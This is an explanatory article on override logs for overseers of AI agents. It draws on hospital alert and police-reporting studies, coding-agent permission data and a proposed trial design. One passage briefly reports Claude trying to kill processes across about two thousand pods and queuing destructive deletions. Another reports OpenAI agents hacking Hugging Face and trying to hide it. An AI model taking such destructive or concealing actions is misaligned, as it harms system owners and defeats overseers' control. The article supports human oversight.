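| No reasons | Click | Click |
| One-sided rule | Click | Write a signed reason that a manager reads |
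| Two-sided rule | Write a signed reason that a manager reads | Write a signed reason that a manager reads |
| Timer | Click | Wait as long as writing usually takes, then click |
| Anonymous reason | Click | Write a reason with no name attached |

The main result would be the share of planted errors that each group accepts. If the one-sided group accepts more than the group that gives no reasons, the rule causes deference. If the timer group accepts as many as the one-sided group, the delay alone could explain the effect. If the anonymous group accepts fewer than the signed group, fear of blame is part of the cause. The researcher should also count mistaken overrides and log who opens the courier records before deciding, to show whether people stop checking or check and then keep quiet.

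Such a study would need about 58 overseers per group, or 290 in all, if each saw 20 planted errors and one person's decisions had a modest correlation of 0.1. If every decision were independent, nearly 400 wrong proposals per group would be enough to detect a ten-point fall in the catch rate. But a careful overseer tends to be careful all day, so 20 decisions by one person carry less information than 20 by different people. To correct for this, the researcher must multiply the number of wrong proposals by 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9. The total of 290 doesn't allow for dropouts or comparisons between several groups.

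The agent's error rate matters too. If only 2% of its proposals are wrong, each overseer has to review 1,000 to see 20 errors. At a 10% error rate, they would need to review only 200, but finding mistakes so often would probably make them more suspicious than they would be at work. The study should also last several weeks, because overseers may take the request for written reasons seriously at first but find it a nuisance by the end of the second week.

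The Home Office could study the rule's effect without planting false recommendations about real people. It could stop requiring explanations from a randomly chosen half of its caseworkers, then have experienced colleagues decide a sample of the accepted and rejected cases again, without seeing the recommendation or the first decision. If the caseworkers who still had to explain rejections accepted more recommendations that the reviewers found inappropriate, Privacy International would have evidence for its criticism. If the two groups did equally well, the ministry would have a better defence than the absence of targets.

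## Do the recorded reasons tell a reader anything?

Requiring a written reason can help in two ways. Having to write it may change what the overseer does, as similar requirements seem to have done for the doctors and the New York police. The entry may also inform someone who reads it later, such as a manager checking decisions or a developer looking for faults in the agent. Either benefit can occur without the other. If an overseer starts typing, thinks again and drops a bad override, the rule has helped even though there is no entry to read. If an entry reveals a fault in the agent, it is valuable even if writing it didn't change the overseer's decision.

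### What doctors typed

The antibiotic trials counted prescriptions, while *A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions* (2022) looks at the reasons doctors typed in response to similar prompts in three Chicago pilot projects. The prompts appeared when a doctor ordered an opioid, a risky drug for an older patient, or a test that an older patient probably didn't need. As in the antibiotic trials, colleagues could see what the doctor typed.

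Fifty clinicians typed 560 reasons, averaging 28.7 characters. Some were a single word, such as "anxiety", "edema" or "discussed". Others were versions of "benefits outweigh risk", which would fit almost any prescription. Three physicians judged how appropriate each reason was and rated 65% of them "uncertain". They had to discuss 70% of the entries before settling on a rating.

Short entries can still be useful. "Four lost parcels, same depot" has 29 characters and would show the retailer's manager why an overseer rejected a closure. "Discussed" is uninformative because it omits what the doctor and patient discussed and how that affected the decision.

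The researchers note that the reviewers saw only the typed reason and not the rest of the patient's record, so an "uncertain" rating doesn't mean the treatment was wrong. They also argue that even brief reasons can help correct the prompts. For example, one doctor justified a urine test with "pt has urinary frequency". The prompt was meant for patients without such symptoms and would not have appeared if the symptom had been on the patient's list of diagnoses. Entries like this show where the record is incomplete or the prompt has the wrong trigger.

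### Angry comments that exposed broken alerts

Stronger evidence for that argument comes from Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston. A student researcher there happened to notice that doctors were typing angry comments when they overrode automatic alerts. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Cranky comments*, then checked the 120 alert rules with at least ten comments each. They compared 4,868 of the 36,369 comments with patients' records and the logic of each rule, and found that 62 rules were broken and another 13 could be improved. These 75 rules made up 27% of all the rules in use, although the comments averaged only about 25 characters.

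One alert told doctors to prescribe a beta blocker, a type of heart drug, to patients already taking one called carvedilol, because the software had filed carvedilol under a different heading. Doctors responded with comments such as "He is on beta blocker!" and "you are stupid". Another alert warned of low potassium when the laboratory had entered a word instead of a number. Correcting the fault cut the number of alerts from 977 a week to 474.

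Ranking the rules by how often they received a comment was slightly worse than chance at identifying the faulty ones. When the researchers instead ranked them by the share of comments with angry words or punctuation, 16 of the top 20 were faulty, compared with about 12 in a random order. The hospital group now sends the team that maintains the alerts a daily email of all comments.

Larger organisations may need help reading the recorded reasons. *Why do users override alerts?* (2024) describes using a language model to summarise 3,919 override comments at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, after researchers had removed blanks and entries such as "na" and "ok".

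The retailer's developers could learn from overrides in the same way. If overseers wrote "agent has the wrong depot" twenty times, the developers would probably find a fault in the address records. But override comments reveal only the faults people notice. If overseers accept the agent's mistakes about disputed signatures, the log will contain no complaints about those mistakes.

### Drug alerts, menus and patients' charts

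Most hospitals' drug alerts produce far less informative reasons. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) covers two hospitals in Riyadh where doctors overrode 4.23 million alerts in two and a half years, 95% of those they received. Doctors had to choose from a menu when they overrode an alert, and could then type a reason.

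| What the doctor recorded | Share of overrides |
|---|---|
| "Physician Approved Override" | 43.4% |
| "No Overridden Reason Selected" | 37.7% |
| "Physician Reviewed Drug Interaction" | 7.8% |
| Another menu option | 10.8% |
| Free text | 0.3% |

The most popular option only repeated that a physician had overridden the alert. Free text was hardly better, since 68% of the 13,461 typed entries were nonsense such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". A few entries explained the decision. One doctor wrote that a patient was struggling with refills due at different times, so the hospital had supplied all the prescriptions that day.

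These empty reasons mostly accompanied reasonable decisions. Two pharmacists checked 307 overrides against patients' records and judged 79% of them appropriate. Many alerts were pointless. For example, a doctor who combined tablets of different strengths to make up one dose could trigger several warnings about duplicates. The pharmacists checked similar numbers of most kinds of alert, however common each kind was, so 79% is not an estimate for all 4.23 million. They approved of only 43% of the overrides they checked for one type of allergy alert. A reader would not have found the inappropriate ones from the menu entries.

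A menu can also lead people to record something that isn't true. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) studied drug-interaction warnings in clinics linked to two Boston hospitals. They examined eight overrides by each of the 62 clinicians who overrode most often. When an override seemed acceptable, they checked the stated reason against the patient's chart.

| Reason selected | Overrides checked | What the chart showed |
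|---|---|---|
| "Will monitor as recommended" | 121 | The clinician ordered the monitoring in 36% |
| "Will adjust dose as recommended" | 35 | The clinician adjusted the dose or monitored the patient properly in 60% |
| "Patient has already tolerated combination" | 78 | The patient had taken both drugs for long enough in 81% |
| "Other", with no explanation | 80 | The notes contained a possible reason in 88% |

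The reasons that promised future action were less reliable than the one that described the past. A reader who believed "will monitor" would have been wrong nearly two-thirds of the time. Some clinicians may have meant to order a test and forgotten, while others may have picked whichever option closed the window. Many clinicians who chose "other" and wrote nothing seem to have had a good reason, but a reader could have found it only by opening the chart. These clinicians overrode more than their colleagues, so the figures may not be typical.

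*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found similar stock reasons in many hospitals, including "will monitor" and "patient tolerated before". Menus seem to encourage such reasons. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), doctors overrode an alert about high blood pressure 742 times, and in 661 cases they chose a promise from the menu, such as "will review chart". In the 98 typed comments, some doctors disagreed with the recommendation, said that the patient couldn't tolerate the drug, or left the decision to another doctor. The only menu option for these reasons was "other".

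The retailer would have the same problem if its menu offered "will monitor account" but not "agent misread the courier record". Its monthly chart of override reasons would then mostly show which reasons the menu's designers had thought of.

### Police officers who learned which boxes to tick

Reasons can also become stock wording when people learn which ones their readers accept. Until March 2013, when New York's police chiefs demanded full written accounts, officers explained street stops mainly by ticking boxes on a form. The boxes came from the 2003 settlement of a lawsuit, in which the police and the plaintiffs agreed on grounds that would satisfy the courts.

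Fagan and Geller's *Following the Script* (2015) analysed about 4.4 million of these stops from 2004 to 2012 and grouped the boxes into nine kinds of reason. Officers could tick several boxes for one stop. They most often cited the place or time of the stop (73% of cases), such as being in a "high crime area". Evasive or "furtive" behaviour came next (55%), followed by "casing" a target or acting as a lookout (36%).

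| | Early in the period | Late in the period |
|---|---|---|
| Stops with an evasive or furtive movement | About 40% (2004) | Over 60% (2011) |
| Stops with five or more boxes ticked | 16.5% (2004) | 29.5% (2012) |
| Average number of boxes ticked | 3.0 (2004) | 3.8 (2012) |
| Stops with a reason under "other" | Nearly 30% (2004) | Just under 20% (2011) |

Officers gave more reasons per stop but less often used "other", the box that let them describe something specific. They were about as likely to tick "high crime area" in the fifth of police precincts with the least crime as in the fifth with the most. Fagan and Geller conclude that officers had developed shared "scripts", ready-made accounts that defeated the legal requirement for specific grounds to suspect each person.

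The researchers acknowledge that better training could also explain why officers ticked more boxes, but it wouldn't explain why officers described so many safe areas as dangerous. The researchers also tested whether the stated reasons helped predict the number of stops in each precinct, after accounting for crime, population and police numbers. For five of seven types of suspected crime, including the reasons increased the share of variation that the model explained by ten percentage points or less. The increase was larger for drug and trespass stops, but partly because boxes such as "drug transaction" restated the suspected crime. This analysis compares precincts, so it can't show that any particular officer's reason was false.

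The "high crime area" result suggests a way to measure whether a reason is informative. A reader wants to know how much more often it appears with good decisions than with bad ones:

odds that the override was correct after reading = odds before reading × (share of correct overrides with this reason ÷ share of mistaken overrides with this reason)

In the earlier invented example, the retailer's overseers made 12 correct overrides and 49 mistaken ones, so any given override had a 20% chance of being correct. If they write "exception appropriate" equally often in both groups, an override with that reason still has a 20% chance of being correct. Suppose instead that they name a depot in 30% of correct overrides and 3% of mistaken ones. An override that names a depot then has about a 71% chance of being correct. To learn which reasons are informative, the retailer must check some overrides independently,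 because the log doesn't record which ones were correct.

### Stops that officers didn't record

A log is also misleading if people act without making an entry. After a court ruled against New York's police in 2013, it required officers to complete a report for every stop and appointed an independent monitor. The monitor's team has compared the reports with body-camera videos.

Denerstein (2024), in *Underreporting of Terry Stops by the NYPD*, found reports for 59% of the stops the team identified in its 2023 sample. Officers also had to label each video by type of encounter. At "Level 3", the person is not free to leave, and the officer must file a stop report. At "Level 2", the officer may ask accusing questions but the person can walk away, and at the time officers didn't have to file a report. The team found reports for 97% of the stops that officers had correctly labelled Level 3, but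 only 17% of those they had mislabelled Level 2.

Denerstein suggests that some officers may have believed the person was free to go, while others may have chosen the lower label to avoid writing the report. The videos can't show which explanation is right. Neglect probably contributed too. ISLG's *An Examination of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices* (2025), a study by a research institute at the City University of New York, found no report for 23% of the people stopped in encounters that officers had labelled as stops.

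The monitor's sample included extra videos of the kinds most likely to be mislabelled, so it overstates the citywide problem. In October 2026 the NYPD Monitor published corrected estimates, which suggest that officers failed to report more than 5,500 stops in 2025, or 18% of the total, compared with 40% in 2022.

Missing reports can't explain much of the long fall in recorded stops. A police spokesperson told the Amsterdam News (2026) that officers reported over 680,000 stops in 2011 and under 30,000 in 2025. Adding the missing 5,500 would barely change that drop. The missing reports matter more to anyone judging whether stops are lawful. If officers skip the report most often when their grounds are weak, the remaining reports will make the police look more careful than they are.

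Since July 2024, New York has also required officers to record lower-level encounters, so they gain less by choosing a lower label. In the first year, officers put 98% of encounters at the lowest level, according to the Legal Defense Fund's *Analyzing the first year of NYC police encounter data*. But officers chose these labels themselves, so the figure doesn't show how many encounters were really stops. Reporting has improved since 2022, but the new law may not be the cause, because in January 2024 the police also began holding meetings where commanders had to answer for missing reports.

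Overseers of an AI agent could avoid the form in a similar way. If the retailer's overseer dislikes a proposed closure, they might keep telling the agent to reconsider until it proposes something milder, then click "approve". The log would record an acceptance, although the overseer had in effect rejected the first proposal.

Even complete entries need a reader who can recognise a bad one. *2025 End of Year Monitor Update* (Denerstein, 2026) reports that supervisors judged 99% of stops lawful in the first half of 2025, while the monitor's team judged 89% lawful. For searches, the figures were 94% and 73%. The department's own auditors used to be similarly lenient, but after working with the monitor's team, they now reach results much closer to the team's. Supervisors could presumably learn to read more critically too, if their own managers wanted them to.

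### Reasons drafted by a language model

When a doctor types "CCCC" as the reason, a reader can at least see that the entry is worthless. With a language model, an overseer can just as easily submit a fluent paragraph that fits the case.

Something like this has already happened in law enforcement. In November 2025, US federal judge Sara Ellis criticised immigration agents in Chicago for using ChatGPT to write reports on their use of force. WTTW News reports that a body-camera video showed an agent asking the tool to compile a narrative from a brief sentence and several images. Ellis wrote that the practice undermined the agents' credibility and "may explain the inaccuracy of these reports" when compared with the footage. Her comments, in a two-sentence footnote to a 223-page opinion (Fortune, 2025), describe one recorded example and don't show how common the practice is. The judge would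 probably have learned more about what the agent had seen from the original sentence than from the finished narrative.

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a plausible account of a decision isn't evidence of what caused it. A language model can suggest a plausible reason for somebody's choice that isn't the actual reason. The paper also cites research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices that experimenters had secretly switched. An overseer's own words are therefore not a reliable record of their thinking either, but they at least show what the overseer knew or noticed. A reason drafted by a language model may not show even this, since it may mention, for example, courier records that the overseer never opened.

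The draft may also persuade people. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of how plausible answers to commonsense questions were. Arguments written by language models for or against an answer shifted those ratings. A drafted reason could plausibly make an override look better to both the overseer who signs it and the manager who reads it, though the experiment did not involve overseers. Liu's experiment on judges who left the writing to someone else suggests that a supplied argument can strengthen an existing bias.

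If a model can write an equally good reason for a correct override and a mistaken one, the ratio in the formula falls towards one. The retailer's managers would then learn less from the log than before, even though it would look better. Nobody appears to have measured how often overseers of AI agents already let a model write their reasons, or how well readers can tell when they do.

### When a rule helps the writer or the reader but not both

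Requiring a written reason can affect the writer without helping a reader. A prompt asking doctors for a reason reduced unneeded prescribing in the main antibiotic trial, but most of the 560 reasons collected through similar prompts were too vague for three physicians to judge. A doctor who cancels an order leaves no reason, so the log contains only the cases in which the prompt didn't change the doctor's mind. A manager therefore can't conclude from a page of weak entries that the rule has failed.

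Recorded reasons can also be useful to a reader without improving the decisions they explain. In the forecasting tournament, process accountability led to less accurate forecasts than outcome accountability but more useful written justifications. The angry comments in Boston exposed dozens of faulty rules, although the doctors who wrote them had still overridden the alerts.

Showing recorded reasons to other people could make overseers more careful but make the log less useful for finding faults. Doctors may take more care when colleagues can see their reasons, but they are then less likely to type comments like "you are stupid", which helped the Boston researchers find broken alerts. If the retailer sends its overseers' reasons to the manager who bought the agent, the overseers may think harder before each override but hesitate to write that the agent keeps getting the depot wrong.

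## What should an override log for AI agents contain?

A log designed for a hospital or a court would miss much of what the overseer of an AI agent does. Doctors, judges and police officers usually make one important decision at a time, while the overseer may face hundreds of small ones in a day. Some of these take effect within seconds, and a few can't be undone.

### How often people refuse or interrupt an agent

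The best figures on approvals come from coding agents such as Claude Code, which the AI company Anthropic makes to write and run software. By default, Claude Code originally asked permission for every file change and every command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to a 2026 article in the newsletter Resilient Cyber. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August.

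Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. They may read plans more carefully than single commands, but judging a plan also depends more on personal preference, and most single commands are routine and safe. A 97% approval rate for single commands therefore doesn't prove that users are careless.

A test with planted errors is more revealing. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This drop is consistent with a growing habit of clicking "approve", although the early and late figures come from different people because each tester saw only one dangerous command.

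The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing at stake, so developers protecting a live system would probably catch more. Anthropic also had a product to promote, an automated check called auto mode, to which it was handing most approvals. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers caught only six of the 116 it missed.

Since August, auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's plans. It hands approvals back to a person if it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. People overseeing an agent in a mode like this see far fewer approval requests, so it is more practical to ask them for a reason each time.

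As of June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had already written rules that approved some commands in advance, and 62% of users had either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. Clicking "don't ask again" accepts actions the agent hasn't proposed yet, so the log should record it as an acceptance, with the name of the person who gave the permission, what it covers and when it ends. In Tencent's coding agent, which IMDA uses as a case study, permission to edit files lasts for one session, and the software can ask again if a command the user has already approved looks suspicious.

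Experienced users also seem to approve less and watch more. In an Anthropic study reported by The Decoder, a technology news site, new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Blockchain News reports that this share passes 40% by a user's 750th session. Over the same period, the share of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) that users interrupt rises from about 5% to 9%. Some interruptions only add information, but others are overrides that a log of refused requests would miss.

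### What the current guidance recommends

IMDA's framework includes the closest thing to official advice on written reasons for overseeing agents. It suggests that organisations can require a written justification for high-risk actions "before approving or rejecting", so reviewers would have to explain approvals as well as rejections. For simple actions, IMDA thinks a plain approval or rejection is enough, and for plans it suggests letting the reviewer make edits.

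IMDA wants people to approve irreversible actions, such as payments and permanent deletions, and unusual ones, such as a delivery route twice the normal length. Requests for approval should be short and make the risk clear. If no supervisor is reachable, the system should refuse the action by default. The retailer's agent would not meet that standard if it closed accounts after 24 hours unless somebody objected.

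Microsoft's draft code of conduct, published in September 2026, sets rules for how its AI models behave. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that models must not try to evade human oversight. *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reports that they must also never resist correction or shutdown and must communicate in ways people can understand. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training, but planned to publish a revised version towards the end of the year to guide its models from 2027.

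A model's acceptance of shutdown is useful only if someone decides to shut it down, and the code leaves that decision to the organisation using the model. Microsoft's separate terms for customers who build on its AI services bar consequential decisions about individuals without appropriate human oversight. Such decisions could well include closing an account that someone uses to run a business.

### When to ask for a reason

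Researchers have tested some practices that would suit an override log, but never on people overseeing a working AI agent. The other practices are inferred from problems in other settings.

Overseers should be able to stop an agent at once and explain later. Anthropic describes an internal session in which Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods, the units in which software runs on a cluster of computers. It had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of graphics processors. Auto mode caught the commands, but a person who noticed them would have had no time to write a reason before stopping them. The antibiotic prompt also let people act without giving a reason, but the trial tested that feature only as part of the whole prompt, so we can only infer that it would help people stop agents.

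A stop should stand even if the overseer never explains it. But if the rule requires a reason for approving an irreversible action and nobody gives one, the agent should wait. This is also an inference, but under this default a missing reason would delay an action such as deleting a database rather than let it go ahead.

The rule should also require reasons for some acceptances. Tao and colleagues found that a full two-sided rule helped students reject flawed suggestions. Requiring reasons for only a random sample of acceptances is an inference from that result, and how the retailer draws the sample matters. If overseers must explain every override and one acceptance in ten, accepting takes a tenth as much effort as overriding, on average. In the earlier model of blame and effort, an overseer who shares the blame with the agent must then be 73% sure the agent is wrong before overriding it,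 the same figure as under a one-sided rule.

Signing some acceptances may make overseers feel more responsible for them, but it barely reduces the imbalance in effort. The retailer could instead pick one *case* in ten before the overseer opens it, and ask for a reason whether they accept or override. In the other nine, an override would need only a code from a menu. Accepting and overriding would then take almost the same effort, and the overseer in the model would need to be about 67% sure before overriding, as with no writing. High-risk actions such as account closures should need a reason either way, as IMDA suggests.

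When there is time, reviewers should be asked for the best case against their decision before they make it. Researchers have tested both asking beforehand and asking for the opposing case on judges and volunteers, with mixed results. The evidence is enough to justify asking this before an account closure, but probably not before a $5 refund.

### What to ask for, and who should read it

Each log entry should contain a short code and one sentence stating a fact about the case. This is an inference from hospital alerts, where codes alone revealed little but short typed comments exposed faulty rules.

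The codes should name things that go wrong with an agent, such as "missed evidence", "misread a record", "policy doesn't fit this case" and "went beyond its task". One code should be "not sure, stopped to check", so that an overseer with a hunch can put the case on hold and add the fact later.

Someone should read the reasons and reply. The best field evidence for having a reader comes from the 2013 order to New York police, though it was not a randomised experiment. The value of replying is an inference. Without replies, overseers can't tell a good reason from a poor one, and may conclude that nobody is reading. A senior colleague would be a better reader than the manager who bought the agent.

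Developers should use the reasons to correct the agent's instructions. The Boston study tested this for alerts, but applying it to agents is an inference. Some products, including AgentClick, already collect such feedback when a person disagrees. X0PA, a recruitment software company in one of IMDA's case studies, lets users override a recommendation and give feedback, which can help refine the system.

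Somebody should check the fact stated in an override before changing the agent's instructions. If an overseer wrongly blames a depot for lost parcels, an unchecked change could lead the agent to trust every claim from that area. The log should also record which version of the instructions the agent was using, so developers can see whether a particular kind of override becomes rarer after a change.

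Managers should not rank overseers by how often they override. IMDA suggests tracking override rates and response times, because a low rate or a very quick decision may be a sign of rubber-stamping. It also suggests using data analysis to find people whose decisions differ sharply from the norm. These measures are reasonable for choosing which cases to audit, but poor for scoring performance. Skilled and unskilled bail judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, so their override rates would not have shown who was skilled. If most overseers approve everything, the one who stands out may be the only one reading the courier records. The advice against ranking is an inference, since no experiment has compared teams with and without such a ranking.

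The agent should not be able to write or edit the log. This is also an inference, but BNN Bloomberg reports that about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the open-source platform Hugging Face in July 2026 and sometimes tried to hide what they had done. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in another of IMDA's case studies, records each step of its payroll agent, including blocked actions, in a tamper-proof log.

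The agent shouldn't draft the overseer's reason for an override. The log should keep the agent's explanation in a separate field from the record of what it did, because an AI model's stated reasoning may not be the cause of its actions.

### A complete entry for the blocked closure

The table shows two invented entries for the same override, in which the overseer stopped the agent from closing the account of the customer with six missing parcels.

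| Field | Complete entry | Boilerplate entry |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Close the account and cancel two open orders | Close the account |
| Can the retailer undo it? | The closure yes, the cancelled orders no | Not recorded |
| Agent's explanation | Six lost-parcel claims in two months; the policy allows three | Refund abuse |
| Agent's instructions | Version of 12 October | Not recorded |
| Records the overseer opened | Summary, order history, courier records | Not recorded |
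| Overseer's action | Rejected the closure before it took effect | Rejected |
| Times | Proposal 10:42, reason 10:48, decision 10:49 | Decision 10:43, reason 17:28 |
| Code | Missed evidence | Other |
| Deciding fact | "Four of the six parcels went through depot 14, which lost 31 others in October." | "Reviewed account history, exception appropriate." |
| Best case against | "The other two parcels went through different depots, and both held phones." | Blank |
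| Who wrote the reason | The overseer, without an AI draft | Not recorded |
| Reader's reply | Senior colleague, next day: "Agreed. I've asked the developers to show the agent depot losses." | None |
| Later check | The courier traced three of the parcels to a theft at the depot, so the override was correct | None |

The logging software can fill in most of each log entry. The overseer picks one code and types two sentences totaling 27 words, which takes about 40 seconds at 40 words a minute.

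The customer keeps the account in both cases, and the overseer who wrote the boilerplate entry may have had equally good reasons. But the developers can't tell from that entry that the agent ignores depot losses, so the agent will probably propose closing the next honest customer's account too.

The list of opened records helps the reader judge the reason. If an overseer cites depot 14 without having opened the courier records, the reader can ask where the fact came from. Some staff will see this list as surveillance, so the retailer should tell them who can see it and why it's kept. The retailer can't do the later check on every case, but it could check a random sample each month.

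The log needs the same fields when the overseer accepts a closure. The overseer would have to name the fact that justified closing the account and the best argument for keeping it open. If the only fact they can find is the agent's own count of claims, they may check the courier records.

### How long the writing takes

Suppose the retailer's overseers review 400 proposals a day and override 24, about the same share as in the earlier invented example. Choosing a code and typing two short sentences takes about a minute, but thinking takes longer. Writing first added almost two minutes to the decisions of Liu's judges, so the table also shows the total at two minutes per reason.

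| Rule | Reasons a day | At one minute each | At two minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides only | 24 | 24 minutes | 48 minutes |
| One case in ten, whatever the decision | 40 | 40 minutes | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| Overrides and one acceptance in ten | About 62 | 1 hour 2 minutes | 2 hours 4 minutes |
| Every decision | 400 | 6 hours 40 minutes | 13 hours 20 minutes |

Explaining all 400 decisions would take one person most of a working day or more, and people would soon start pasting their reasons. Explaining one case in ten would take less than an hour and a half, even at the slower pace. Entering codes for the other 22 or so overrides would add about two minutes, at five seconds each.

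The sample won't catch many errors by itself. In the earlier example, overseers without a rule missed 8 errors in 1,000 proposals, or about three a day at this volume. A sample of a tenth of the cases would include about one of those errors every three days. The sample is useful mainly if it changes how people decide the other cases, and the retailer would have to test whether it does.

### How an organisation could test its own rule

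A company could rotate its overseers through four versions of the approval screen: no required reasons, a one-sided rule, a two-sided rule, and a pause that locks both buttons for as long as writing a reason usually takes. Each overseer would use each version for five weeks, in random order, and the company would exclude the first week of data from each period because people would still be getting used to the change.

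This design needs far fewer people than giving each overseer a single version, because it compares each overseer's results across versions. If the company plants one error a day, each overseer sees 20 in the four weeks that count. About 20 overseers would then usually be enough to detect a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 50% between two versions. Separate groups would need about 58 overseers per version. The estimate of 20 assumes that each version affects careful and careless people about equally, and that habits from one version don't carry over into the next.

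The planted errors should resemble mistakes the agent has made, but involve invented customers. Approving a planted error must have no effect, as in Anthropic's test, where only the text of the request changed. If each overseer reviews 200 proposals a day and 2% are already wrong, one more error raises the rate to about 2.5%, an increase people are unlikely to notice. Some of the planted errors should be expensive and irreversible, and some should come late in the shift, when approving may have become a habit.

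Staff should know that the company sometimes plants errors, but not when. Managers shouldn't use the results to discipline anyone, or overseers will spend their time looking for the planted errors.

Experienced colleagues could review a random sample of rejected proposals to count mistaken overrides, without knowing which screen the overseer had used. The company should also measure the time spent on each case and check whether overseers are avoiding the form, for example through edits, retries or standing permissions.

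Before the trial starts, the company should set a dollar cost for each kind of mistake. The table uses invented results for 1,000 proposals, 20 of them wrong. A missed error costs $500, a mistaken override costs $10, and each written reason or pause costs $1 of staff time.

| | No reasons | Reasons for overrides | Reasons for every decision | Pause before every decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals caught | 60% | 50% | 70% | 65% |
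| Right proposals blocked | 5% | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| Cost of mistakes | $4,490 | $5,196 | $3,294 | $3,892 |
| Cost of writing or waiting | $0 | $30 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Total | $4,490 | $5,226 | $4,294 | $4,892 |

With these results, asking for reasons only for overrides would be the worst choice, even though it blocks the fewest correct proposals. Asking for reasons for every decision prevents $1,196 worth of mistakes, but writing them costs $1,000. If asking about one case in ten kept the whole benefit, the total would fall to about $3,400, so the company should test that version next. If the pause had prevented as many mistakes as the writing, the choice would depend on whether the developers used the reasons.

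The trial would last 20 weeks, and the developers may well update the agent in that time. The overseers use the versions of the screen in different orders, so some would be using each version on the day of an update. The company should apply the update to everyone at once, so that a better agent doesn't make one version look better than it is.
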